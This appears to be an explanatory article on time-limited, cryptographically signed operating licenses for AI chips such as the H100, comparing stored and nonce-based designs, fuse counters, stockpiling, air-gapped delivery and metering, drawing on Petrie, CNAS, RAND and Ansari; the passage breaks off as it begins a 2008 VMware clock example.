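# Time-limited operating licenses for AI chips

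## What an operating license for a chip is, and why shipping and storage matter

An operating license is a short, digitally signed message that lets one computer chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When that usage allowance runs out, the chip stops or becomes too slow to be of much use until it receives another license. The proposals concern AI accelerators, typically NVIDIA's H100, which are specialized processors that data centers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The issuer, the party that signs the licenses, could be a regulator, a company or a group of states. It could halt chips it has never seen by declining to sign new licenses for them. No AI chip is publicly known to ship with such a scheme for governance.

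*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chip itself reads an operating license, which is unrelated to an export license (a government's approval of a sale). An operating license is also different from a permit for a large training run, which some regulatory proposals would require of AI developers.

### Chips between two inspected sites

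Suppose two rival governments have agreed to limit large training runs, and each lets the other's inspectors into its data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech way to track the hardware, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their buildings. An operator then wants to move 10,000 accelerators to a newer building a thousand miles away for ordinary commercial reasons. The chips leave the cameras' view, travel by truck, and wait in a warehouse because the new site's power connection is late, so inspectors don't see them again for six weeks.

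Chips can do a lot of computing in six weeks. Ten thousand H100s, each running at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, would complete roughly 10^25 operations in thirty days. As Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. To use crated chips, someone would have to unpack, power, cool and connect them, then repack them afterwards. That would probably be hopeless for a small company, but it might be feasible for a government with a building ready. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could also let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each share one large run.

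Seals and trackers can help detect theft or tampering, but they don't prevent anyone from using the chips. Inspectors at the destination can learn from a broken seal that someone opened a crate, but only after the computing is over, when copies of the trained model may be anywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls for a registry that follows every high-performance chip from owner to owner, but states that such tools provide visibility and do not directly restrict use. If a shipment never arrives, the other party can use even a perfect tracker only to learn what happened to the chips.

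So a party to the agreement would prefer chips that cannot compute during the trip. Licensing might come close to that. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, argues that stolen chips would not function for long, that a smuggler would have to lie to the regulator to obtain more licenses, and that a regulator whose inspectors found chips missing could stop licensing them. But a chip that accepted a large license the day before departure may still have most of it left during the trip. How much the chip can compute on the way depends on its leftover allowance, which is the running time and unused licenses that leave the monitored site with it.

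### Why the chip stops unless someone renews its license

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rejects disabling distant chips by sending them a command to stop, because no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that sit in unknown places, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. Whoever holds the chips can disconnect them from the network, so a stop command would work only if the holder were willing to obey it.

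The licensing designs therefore let a chip run only if it has recently received permission, an arrangement that engineers call a deadman's switch. If the holder cuts the cable, no new permission can arrive, and the chip stops working when the last one expires. Because the holder has to request permission, the issuer does not have to locate the chips, reach them, or notice in time that they have gone missing. For the shipment, the issuer would not sign a license until inspectors at the new site reported that the chips had arrived.

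Expiring licenses can disrupt honest operators, because a chip stops when its license runs out, whether it has been stolen or its data center has lost its connection. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. An issuer that grants thirty days of running time and changes its mind on the second day must also wait for the other twenty-eight to run out. Shorter licenses reduce that wait and leave less running time on a stolen chip, but they require more frequent renewals.

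The chip does not need to be online for any of this. It checks the license itself, which is why much of the literature calls the scheme offline licensing. The license can arrive on a storage device, so data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security can use the scheme too. In Petrie's firmware design, the process at its simplest would have the owner of such a site collect its chips' identity numbers and email them to the regulator.

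### Keys, signatures and nonces

A chip that enforces its own operating license must check that the license is genuine, which it does by verifying a public-key signature. This method uses two mathematically linked keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the signer held the private key and that nobody has altered the message since. It does not show that the signer was honest or well informed, and if someone steals the private key, it no longer shows who signed the message.

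The license issuer keeps the private key, and every chip carries the matching public key. An attacker who takes a chip apart therefore finds nothing that can be used to forge a license. The public key need not be secret, but it must be hard to replace, because a chip with the wrong public key would accept licenses from the wrong issuer. Most designs also use two other key pairs, which are easy to mix up.

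| Private key | Who holds it | What a valid signature shows, if the key is safe |
|---|---|---|
| License key | The issuer | The issuer approved this license |
| Firmware key | The chip's manufacturer | The manufacturer approved this firmware |
| Device key | The chip itself | This particular chip produced this report |

Firmware is the low-level program that runs inside a chip and manages it. In the earliest detailed design, it also reads the license, counts use and halts the chip. Anyone who could load different firmware could leave out these functions. Secure boot guards against this by checking at power-on that the firmware is signed by the chip's manufacturer, and the chip runs only if it is. O'Gara and colleagues see licensing as closely related to secure boot, since a chip with secure boot already won't work until it has verified a signature.

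The chip uses its device key for attestation, which means signing a report on its own state, such as its firmware version. The manufacturer keeps a list of every chip's public key, so an issuer can check a report from a chip in another country. An attacker who extracted the device key could produce the same reports on a different machine, so the chip has to hide the key even from its owner.

The last piece is the nonce, a number used once. Without a nonce or a similar safeguard, an owner could reuse the same valid license indefinitely, since its signature would remain valid. The chip can prevent this by generating a large random number, which the owner passes to the issuer. The issuer signs a license for that number only, and the chip rejects licenses for any other number. With 128 random bits, the chance that a chip ever repeats a number from an earlier license is negligible, on the order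 of 10^-25 or less. This is a challenge-based license. Other designs use a stored license, which the issuer creates for a chip's identity number and the owner can keep for later. The type of license directly affects what can travel with a shipment.

### From export control to treaties

The idea grew out of American export controls. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on sales of AI chips and asked for technical proposals to support them. Two reports followed in January 2024. One was *Secure, Governable Chips*, written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid, up-to-date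 operating license. The report compares the license to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and presents its approach as an alternative to secret monitoring or "back doors". A license fits that description, since the issuer need not see anything that the chip computes.

In the other report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, described offline licensing as having three parts: the license, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows the chip when the license runs out. In their version, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its computing performance rather than shutting down completely.

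Both reports surveyed a range of mechanisms and left the details open. In April 2024 Petrie worked out what he called the simplest possible version, which manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips they had already sold. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and he inferred from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 already had the most important security features. He conceded that physical attacks could defeat the design, but thought they would be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. His 2025 design addresses that weakness by moving the license check into thousands of small circuits spread over the chip.

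By then, Al Ramiah and colleagues had put the idea to a second use, making offline licensing one component of a "Compute Pause Button", a proposed global regime for halting dangerous training runs. The authority would routinely renew licenses in normal times but could refuse if a chip moved to a prohibited country or turned out to belong to a disallowed buyer. They took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, who studied how the US and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance and therefore assumed that any cheater would be a well-resourced state.

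The license itself barely changed between 2024 and 2025. But a scheme that can ruin the resale value of stolen chips may be far too weak to enforce a treaty, because a treaty violator is a much harder opponent than a smuggler.

### Who might attack the scheme

Aarne and his co-authors distinguished three settings, which other writers have since adopted. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery, like a data-center company that wants to skip some paperwork. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught, like a government that borrows the 10,000 chips for six weeks and wants them to look untouched on arrival. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. The clearest case would be a state that has left the agreement and kept the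 chips.

Which defenses are useful depends on the setting. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves a lasting mark, could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips. Inspectors can do so when a shipment arrives, so tamper evidence should be a serious worry for a government that tampers covertly and still delivers the chips. It would not trouble a state that never delivers them. Only hardware that resists the attack is useful against such a state, and it has to resist for as long as the attacker keeps trying.

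The three settings combine the attacker's budget with the attacker's fear of discovery, though the two can vary independently. For example, a gang that steals a truckload of accelerators has no inspection to fear and not much money for laboratories. Petrie draws the lines a little differently. His main threat is a clandestine non-state project with about a billion dollars, and his ambitious one is a nation-state that attacks the chips openly.

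The number of chips an attack can compromise matters as much as the skill it requires. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. By that standard, an attack that needs weeks of expert work on each chip is tolerable, but one that someone can repeat cheaply on the whole shipment is not. Ansari reasons similarly about states, which have laboratories that can open and edit individual chips but could not plausibly afford to do so thousands of times. He sees a greater danger in a backdoor added during design or manufacturing, because it would reach every chip in a production run.

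### How ready the idea is

Ansari reviewed the literature up to 2026 and rated twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are technically plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to implementation. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not on tests, and followed the more cautious source where sources disagreed.

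| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement by withholding licenses | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Attestation tied to licenses | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D against determined attackers |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
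| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

Many states will not accept chips that a foreign government can turn off, and better engineering would not remove that objection. The political rating for remote disablement reflects this.

These ratings seem more pessimistic than Petrie's estimate of months, but the two mostly address different things. Petrie estimated the time to write firmware for existing chips, and his design leaves physical attacks largely unaddressed. Ansari's ratings for off-switches and licensing concern enforcement in hardware, which has to deal with those attacks. One commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which already requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain processor functions. It shows that a chip can gate its functions behind a license, but it is little evidence of whether the license would hold against a customer with a well-equipped laboratory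 and a strong motive to run the chip. CNAS acknowledged in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies do not usually aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

CNAS estimated that closing that gap would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of serious effort. More than two years later, Ansari still found no working prototype of hardware-enforced licensing in the literature. He also repeats an estimate that chips with such mechanisms would need another four years after development to become widespread enough. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are making more and more chips without these mechanisms, and a firmware update may be the only way to ever add licensing to those chips.

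## What a license contains and how the chip checks it

A license should work on one chip, once, for a limited amount of computing. A signature alone can't ensure this, because it stays valid on every copy of the license. James Petrie has published two detailed designs that handle copying differently. His 2024 design uses stored licenses, and the chip records which ones it has accepted, while his 2025 design uses challenge-based licenses and keeps no such record.

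### The fields of a stored license

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a license as a small file containing the chip's device ID, the license number, a usage allowance measured in ticks of the chip's clock, and a signature. His example license allows 10^15 ticks. An H100's clock ticks a little under two billion times a second, so that license would last about six days.

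Suppose a chip has accepted eleven licenses so far, and its owner has copied license number 12 into its memory. The chip starts up, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine, and the firmware then makes four checks:

1. The device ID in the license has to match the chip's own.
2. The license number has to be higher than any the chip has accepted before. Here 12 is higher than 11, so the license passes.
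3. The allowance has to be a reasonable amount, for instance not a negative one.
4. The signature has to fit the rest of the file and the issuer's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware also protects the key from replacement.

If the license fails any check, the chip sends an error message requesting a new one and does no computing until it has a valid license. If the license passes, the chip records number 12 as used, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every tick. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for license 13, which the owner can load in advance. Petrie wants chips to hold several licenses at a time so that renewals don't interrupt work.

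In its last steps, the chip should record the license, confirm that the record went through, and only then add the allowance. Otherwise an owner who could block the recording would get the running time and still have an unused license.

The signature already guarantees that nobody has altered the allowance, so the third check presumably guards against mistakes by the issuer, or against a value that the meter would misread as enormous.

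O'Gara and colleagues describe how each of the other checks prevents a different abuse. Each check also depends on something in the chip that the owner must not be able to change.

| Part of the license | Abuse it prevents | What the owner must not be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Forgery: the owner writes a license without the issuer | The issuer's public key in the chip |
| License number | Reuse: the owner loads the same license again | The chip's record of accepted licenses |
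| Device ID | Sharing: the owner copies one license to many chips | The chip's identity number |

Al Ramiah and colleagues identify forgery as a key enforcement risk. With a standard signature method, though, the realistic danger is that someone steals the private key or replaces the public key.

Sharing a license would do more damage than reusing one, for the same effort. If chips had no device ID, or one that the owner could edit, a single license could run every accelerator in a shipment of 10,000. For a chip that has secure memory but no ID, Petrie suggests generating a random ID and storing it in that memory. The ID doesn't have to be secret, and the owner must be able to read it to quote it when requesting a license.

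O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any license with a number lower than the last one it used. Read literally, that rule would let an owner load the latest license repeatedly, since its number is equal and not lower. Petrie's version prevents this by requiring a larger number each time. It also means that an owner who loads license 14 before license 13 can never use 13. This could annoy an honest operator, but the chip only has to store the highest number so far.

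Other proposals put more into the license. Scher and Thiergart suggest including an expiration date and the chip's identity, and in their treaty setting the other party to the agreement could sign the license. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents after their release, describes a license containing a budget, a time window, the identity of a particular model and a policy. These fields would be useful only if the chip could check them. To enforce an expiration date, for example, a chip needs the current date, which it can't get from a count of its own clock ticks alone.

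### Why the chip needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite

The owner controls the machine that holds the record of accepted licenses. If the chip keeps this record in ordinary flash memory, which outsiders can usually write to easily, the owner can change the highest accepted number from 12 back to 11. The chip will then accept license 12 again, and the owner can repeat this to run the chip indefinitely on one license.

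If the chip signs its own record, it can detect edits, but Petrie points out that this doesn't stop a replay, in which the owner restores an earlier copy of the memory. The old copy's signature is still valid, because the chip signed it when 11 was the highest number. Encryption would fail for the same reason. The chip has nothing to compare the restored record with, so it can't tell that the record is out of date.

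The chip needs at least one monotonic counter, which is a number that can never return to an earlier value. Chips with rollback protection already need one to store the oldest firmware version they will accept. Petrie proposes using the same kind of memory for licenses: eFuses, which are tiny links that the chip can blow but never repair. This adds no new point of failure, because anyone who could reset the fuses could already load old firmware that has no licensing.

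However, a chip has a limited number of fuses. Accepting a license has to leave a permanent mark, which uses up at least one fuse, so a chip with 100 spare fuses can accept at most 100 licenses in its lifetime. Cleverer encoding can't get around this limit. An ordinary binary counter, for example, goes from 3 to 4 by changing 011 to 100, which would require the chip to repair two blown fuses. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest blowing fuses one after another. They expect this to be practical only for events that are rare and never reach a high count, such as license activations.

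Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip has to last five years, its supply of fuses sets a minimum for the average length of a license:

| Spare fuses | Average license length needed to last five years |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 261 | 7 days |
| 1,826 | 1 day |

Petrie accepts larger licenses so that the chip needs fewer fuses. But with 50 fuses, an issuer who wanted to stop a chip might have to wait more than a month for its current license to run out. That delay would make the design a poor basis for a treaty meant to halt dangerous training quickly.

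Restarts make the shortage worse because, in this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its license. It then needs a new license, and another fuse, every time it starts. A chip with 100 spare fuses that restarted once a week would use them all in less than two years, after which it could never accept another license. An issuer would have to know the number of spare fuses before choosing how long licenses should last. Petrie says it isn't clear how much space remains in the H100's secure memory. This is a gap in the case for adding licenses to existing chips by a firmware update, because the amount of space could determine whether weekly licenses are possible.

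### Saving licenses for a later cutoff

A stored license remains valid until the chip uses it or accepts one with a higher number. Operators with unreliable connections can therefore save licenses for later, but so can operators who expect the issuer to stop signing new ones. Petrie calls the second practice license stockpiling.

An operator could stockpile licenses without doing anything that looked suspicious. Suppose the issuer sends every chip a one-week license each week, and the operator keeps a tenth of its chips switched off, in rotation. Chips don't use up their licenses while they are off, so after a year the operator has saved about five weeks of running time per chip. If the issuer then stopped signing, 10,000 H100s could keep training for those five weeks and, at 40 percent of their peak speed, complete a little more than 10^25 operations. An issuer that counted only the licenses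 it had sent couldn't distinguish this stockpiling from ordinary downtime.

Petrie's remedy is to issue new licenses only after proof that the chip has accepted the old ones. The chip would use attestation to report the highest license number it has accepted, signing the report with its device key. The issuer would compare this number with that of the last license it sent. A strict issuer would refuse to send license 13 until the chip reported that it had accepted license 12, so the owner could hold at most one unused license per chip, besides the one in use.

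This should work fairly well if the device key is safe. The owner gains nothing by sending an old report, because it would show fewer licenses used. The owner also can't load five licenses at once to satisfy the issuer and keep the running time, because the chip accepts a new license only when it starts up or when the previous allowance reaches zero. The owner could restart the chip repeatedly to mark licenses as used, but each restart would discard the remaining running time. But an owner who extracted the device key could stockpile licenses while appearing to have none.

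Commercial processors already produce reports of this sort. Intel (2022) documents the attestation service in its On Demand licensing scheme. Each processor has its own protected inventory number and a counter of powered-up time that only increases. A customer can obtain signed fingerprints of the memory regions that hold the processor's license state and its usage meter. According to code published by OpenBMC, an open-source project for server-management firmware, the license records include a license ID, a processor inventory number and a revision number. An issuer of operating licenses would need much the same information from an AI chip, so the reporting format, at least, should not require new research.

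Petrie rates license reports as medium in importance, below firmware verification and secure memory. That ranking makes sense for his original purpose of making stolen and smuggled chips useless, since a thief is unlikely to have been saving licenses for a year. It makes less sense for a treaty, because a government that expects to leave an agreement has a strong reason to save licenses first. The other party would therefore want these reports from the first day.

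Another remedy is to give each license an expiration date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving chips a real-time clock, which tracks the actual date, so that a chip could reject a license after that date. Saved licenses would then expire without the chip having to report anything. However, the owner could try to slow the clock or interfere with its power supply.

### Licenses that answer a random number

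Petrie's 2024 paper also describes a fallback for chips with no secure memory to spare. At start-up, such a chip would generate a request containing random data, and the owner would send it to the regulator. If the regulator had already approved the chip, it could sign and return the request immediately. Petrie considered this more complex than keeping a record, but the regulator would no longer have to trust a record in the owner's possession.

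By 2025 the fallback had become the main design. Each of the thousands of small license-checking circuits on the chip, which Petrie calls security blocks, would need its own license from the issuer. When the chip powers on, every block sets its allowance to zero and outputs a new 128-bit nonce. The owner sends the nonces to the issuer, which signs a license for each one if it approves. The owner then loads the licenses onto the chip. If the signature is genuine and the license matches the block's current nonce, the block increases its allowance. While the allowance is above zero, the block lets its part of the chip work and subtracts one for each operation. The owner can load a new license before the allowance runs out, so that the chip doesn't stop.

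The nonce prevents licenses from being reused without requiring a permanent record. It also prevents licenses from being shared, because another block, on the same chip or a different one, will have generated a different number. The signature still prevents forgery, and the public key is now part of the circuit, so a firmware change can't alter it.

Unlike the stored license, the random nonce does not identify a particular chip, and Petrie's main security block contains no secret with which to sign its request. An owner with two chips and permission to run one could therefore submit nonces from either. Each license would still run only one block once, so the issuer would control the total amount of computing but not which chips did it. This may not matter when all the chips sit in one approved building, but it matters a lot when some are missing, since an operator could leave a declared chip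 idle and use its licenses on an undeclared one. The issuer could prevent this by requiring the chip to sign its requests with a device key, but the chip would then again have to hide a secret from its owner, which Petrie's design otherwise avoids.

Nonces mostly prevent owners from stockpiling licenses. An owner can't request next month's license today because next month's nonce doesn't exist yet, and can hold only one unused license per block at a time. As Petrie depicts the process, a block that loses power restarts with a new nonce, so its unused license no longer works.

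An owner could still stockpile operating time on a chip while it is running, because each valid license adds to the allowance and Petrie does not specify a maximum. If the issuer signed every request it received, an owner could renew repeatedly in one afternoon and build up months of operating time. That would be the issuer's mistake, and one it could notice, since it receives all the requests. The issuer could prevent this by limiting how often it signs, or the chip's designers could cap the allowance. A power cut would also erase the accumulated time, whereas a file of stored licenses would survive.

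### The odds that a nonce repeats

The scheme would fail if a block happened to generate a nonce that the issuer had signed before, because the owner could then supply the old license. Petrie estimates the chance of this by imagining a large fleet at the end of its life, and supposing in effect that the attacker has kept every license ever issued to it. He gives the number of past licenses as about 36 trillion. A 128-bit nonce can take 2^128 values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so the chance that a new nonce matches one of the old licenses is:

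36 × 10^12 ÷ (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 10^-25

He makes a mistake in calculating the 36 trillion figure. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses per block per day, and five years of 365 days, which gives 3.65 trillion and would make the chance about 10^-26. His printed figure is right for a chip with 10,000 blocks, a number he uses elsewhere in the paper. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

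The chance that one new nonce matches an old license is about 10^-25, but an attacker could try many nonces. If an attacker had 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each and made every block generate a new nonce once a second for a year, that would be about 3 × 10^15 attempts. The chance of even one match would be roughly one in three billion. A match would unlock only one block on one chip, and the other 9,999 blocks on that chip would still need a license.

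All of this assumes that the nonces are really random. In practice, a weakness in the random number generator is a much more likely cause of failure than bad luck. If an attacker could influence the generator until only 40 of the 128 bits were unpredictable, it could produce only about 1.1 trillion different nonces. Even by the lower count, the issuer would have signed more licenses than that, and an attacker with a large collection of old licenses would often find a match. Petrie defends against this by combining several independent sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to control all of them.

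Because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound, Petrie also describes a block that doesn't use one. It forms each nonce from its own ID and a count of the licenses it has used, so no nonce can repeat. The count has to survive a loss of power, so this block needs the one-way memory that random nonces made unnecessary. Petrie calculates that daily licenses over five years would require about 2,000 antifuse bits, which the block can write once and never erase. He has room for them because he is designing a new circuit rather than looking for spare space in an old one.

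This variant may also bring back stockpiling, which random nonces prevent by making it impossible to request licenses early. If the current nonce ends in 500, the owner knows the next will end in 501 and could request many future licenses at once. The issuer would have to notice that these requests were ahead of schedule and refuse them.

### What a round trip costs

Each renewal under the challenge-based design requires one message out of the data center and one back in. This is a small burden for a site with an internet connection. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kB, evidently per chip, since 1,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 16 kB. Ten thousand chips would therefore send roughly 100 to 160 MB per renewal, which would easily fit on a cheap storage device.

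With Petrie's figures of a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip, and two licenses per block per day, the issuer would have to sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 per second. Computers can do that, but the private key would be in constant use. An issuer of stored licenses could sign once per chip per week and keep the key offline the rest of the time.

The outgoing data may be the hardest part to accept at an air-gapped site, where computers are deliberately kept off all networks. Security staff would have to approve a file of random numbers, called nonces, leaving the building at every renewal. They could not tell by looking whether the numbers were really random, because well-encrypted secrets look the same. Petrie acknowledges that the nonces may raise concerns about data leaks, especially from air-gapped data centers.

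The harm would depend on what a compromised chip was trying to leak. Ten kilobytes is plenty for passwords or encryption keys, but leaking the parameters of a one-terabyte AI model at 100 MB per renewal would take about 10,000 renewals, or more than thirteen years at two renewals a day. So the nonces are an unlikely way to steal a large model, but a site that handles military secrets might still refuse to send them.

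### Delivering licenses to air-gapped sites

Stored licenses suit these sites much better. Once the issuer has the device IDs, data only has to travel into the site. The delivery doesn't need to be secure, because copied licenses wouldn't work on other chips and altering a license would invalidate its signature. The worst a dishonest courier could do to the licenses is lose them or deliver them late.

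*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that offline licensing can accommodate military systems, industrial controls and sensitive government installations, which may lack a steady connection. But the paper also calls for governed hardware to attest to its compliance at regular intervals, with an oversight authority checking the results, so these sites would still need a way to send out their reports.

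Stockpiling creates the same conflict, because an issuer that sends stored licenses inward and gets nothing back can't tell whether the chips are using them or the owner is saving them. If the issuer asks for signed reports to find out, the site has to send data out, and the main advantage of stored licenses over nonces shrinks to a smaller file and a less urgent schedule. The only way to limit stockpiling while keeping delivery one-way is to put an expiration date on the license and a trustworthy clock in the chip.

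Power cuts also disrupt an air-gapped site much more if it uses nonces. Suppose the courier's round trip takes two days. With stored licenses, a chip that restarts loses the rest of its current license but can load the next one from memory and continue within minutes. With nonces, the chip restarts with no allowance and a new nonce, and it sits idle for two days until the courier returns. If the power fails again during that time, the chip generates another nonce, the licenses that arrive won't match it, and the courier has to make the trip again.

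| | Stored license (2024 design) | Challenge-based license (2025 design) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory needed | One-way memory for the license record, with at least one fuse per license, plus a fixed device ID | No permanent record if nonces are random; about 2,000 one-way bits per block if they come from a counter |
| Air-gapped use | Device IDs go out once, then licenses come in; regular outgoing reports if the issuer wants proof of use | Nonces go out and licenses come back at every renewal, with about 10 kB leaving per chip |
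| Stockpiling | Possible unless the issuer requires proof that old licenses are spent, or the chip can enforce an expiration date | At most one unused license per block, but a running chip can build up allowance if the issuer signs too often |
| After a power cut | The rest of the current license is lost; the chip can load another stored license at once | The allowance returns to zero; the chip waits for a new round trip to the issuer |

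## How a license runs out: clocks, counters and power cuts

An issuer that grants a chip "a week" has to decide whether the chip should count calendar days, time spent running, or work done. It also has to decide whether the chip should lose its remaining allowance when it loses power. These choices matter most for a chip that spends a month switched off in a warehouse.

### Four kinds of expiry

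A license can expire on a calendar date, such as June 30, whether or not anyone has used it. To enforce this, the chip needs a clock that keeps the date. A chip stored in a warehouse from June 1 to July 1 will reject the license when it comes out, as long as its clock kept running.

A license can instead grant running time, which is used up only while the chip is on. Petrie's 2024 design measures running time in clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. A license can also grant an amount of work, such as a number of arithmetic operations, a volume of memory traffic or a quantity of energy. With either kind of license, a chip that sits in a warehouse for a month uses up none of its allowance.

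Finally, the chip can keep its allowance in memory that loses its contents without power. Switching the chip off then erases the allowance immediately, no matter how long the chip stays off.

| What ends the license | After a month switched off | If the owner slows the clock involved |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Expired, if the chip's calendar clock kept running | More days and more work |
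| Running time (clock cycles) | Unchanged | More days, about the same work |
| An amount of work | Unchanged | More days, the same work |
| Loss of power | Gone since the moment of switch-off | No effect |

Most designs combine two of these. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip counts cycles and also loses the rest of its current license at power-off. Suppose a chip is packed for shipping with license 12 half used and license 13 saved on a storage device. A month later, the rest of license 12 is gone, but license 13 is still good for its full term. In Petrie's 2025 design, every allowance returns to zero at power-on, so none is left after shipping.

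Scher and Thiergart suggest licenses with expiration dates, which could also set a fixed number of operations or a fixed amount of clock time. In *Resourced Authority*, the device halts when either its budget or its time window runs out. The paper requires that the device's moment-to-moment operation not depend on reaching the issuer, so the device can't ask a server for the date at every check and has to keep track of the date itself.

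An expiration date can be either the last date on which a chip can activate a license or the date on which the chip halts. O'Gara and colleagues describe the first kind. If that date were June 30, a chip that activated a thirty-day license on June 29 could run until late July. An issuer who wanted all computing to stop on June 30 would need the second kind, as in *Resourced Authority*.

### A license for 10^15 clock cycles

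Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, but he doesn't give a clock speed. If the chip runs at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles per second), which is a plausible assumption for an H100 under load, the license lasts:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

At 2 GHz the license would last 5.8 days of running time. A chip that runs every other day would take about two weeks to use it up, ignoring the license time it loses by switching off.

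Operators can often lower a chip's clock speed to save power. At half speed the license would last 13.6 days, but the chip would do half as much each day, so the total work would stay about the same. An H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed would complete roughly 2.4 × 10^20 operations on one license, and 10,000 H100s with one license each would complete 2.4 × 10^24. That is about a quarter of the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

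The total isn't perfectly fixed. A chip's memory usually runs on a separate clock, and the chip often sits idle for many cycles while it waits for data. If the owner slows the arithmetic but not the memory, the chip spends fewer cycles waiting and does more work per cycle. Its circuits limit how much it can do per cycle, so a chip that already reaches 40 percent of its peak could gain at most a factor of 2.5, and it would run far more slowly the whole time, which seems tolerable for an issuer.

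Slowing a calendar clock is much more useful to a cheater. If a chip's calendar clock runs at half speed, a seven-day license lasts fourteen real days. The chip can compute at full speed throughout, so the owner gets twice the work. If the owner can set the clock back whenever the expiry date comes near, the license never expires.

A cycle-based license therefore has to count the cycles of the clock that drives the arithmetic. If the meter counted the cycles of some other clock, the owner could slow that clock without slowing the arithmetic. Petrie expects AI chips to have several hardware clocks and suggests comparing them to detect tampering.

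### What the chip should meter

Petrie had other reasons for choosing clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, and they are the closest stand-in for usage time, which is simple to write into a regulation. He also wanted only to switch chips on or off, which doesn't require finer measurements.

The drawback is that an idle chip still uses up cycles while it is on. A company whose chips were busy half the time would need nearly twice as many licenses for the same work, unless the chips lowered their clock speed when idle. The 2025 design has the opposite problem. Its security blocks count operations, so an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as it stays plugged in. The licenses that Petrie describes as valid for days would last that long only on a busy chip, and could last for months on an idle one.

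Metering other quantities would reveal more about what a chip is doing. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list from the RAND report that matches each meter with the kind of computing that would raise its count. Each meter also gives owners a reason to use less of whatever it counts, which they can often do through ordinary engineering.

| What the chip meters | What drives it up | How an owner could get more from the same allowance |
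|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Switch to integer arithmetic |
| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication | Switch to floating-point arithmetic |
| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results, training data | Reuse data already on the chip |
| Data moved between chips | Training or running a model across many chips | Exchange results less often |
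| Energy | Any heavy use | Run at a more efficient speed |
| Clock cycles | Any use | Keep the chip busier |

An issuer could limit several of these at once. Much of the counting hardware already exists. According to Ansari, who draws on the RAND report, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic over the links to other chips and to the rest of the server. A licensing scheme would have to add logic that sets maximum values for the counters from the license.

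But these are performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. The user can control and reset them, so they can't enforce a license. O'Gara and colleagues call for secure meters that can be reset only under allowed conditions, such as when a new license arrives. They leave open how to build these meters and how to protect the readings on their way to the rest of the chip.

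Altered firmware could ignore the meter, but an attacker with physical access might also tamper with the wires that carry the signals, without changing the firmware. Petrie considers this hard to prevent in general. He repeats a suggestion from RAND to take several readings and check that they agree. For example, if a chip draws full power while its cycle counter barely moves, someone has probably tampered with the counter. He adds that a failed check must carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current license, because otherwise an attacker could keep trying. An honest operator with a faulty sensor would face the same penalty, losing up to 6.8 days of running time in his example.

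### Setting the clock back: VMware in August 2008

Software licenses have commonly used calendar dates for decades, and one well-documented failure shows how little those dates can enforce when the owner sets the clock. VMware sells ESX, a program that lets one physical server run many virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. In the summer of 2008, VMware released an ESX update containing a timeout that it had left switched on by mistake.

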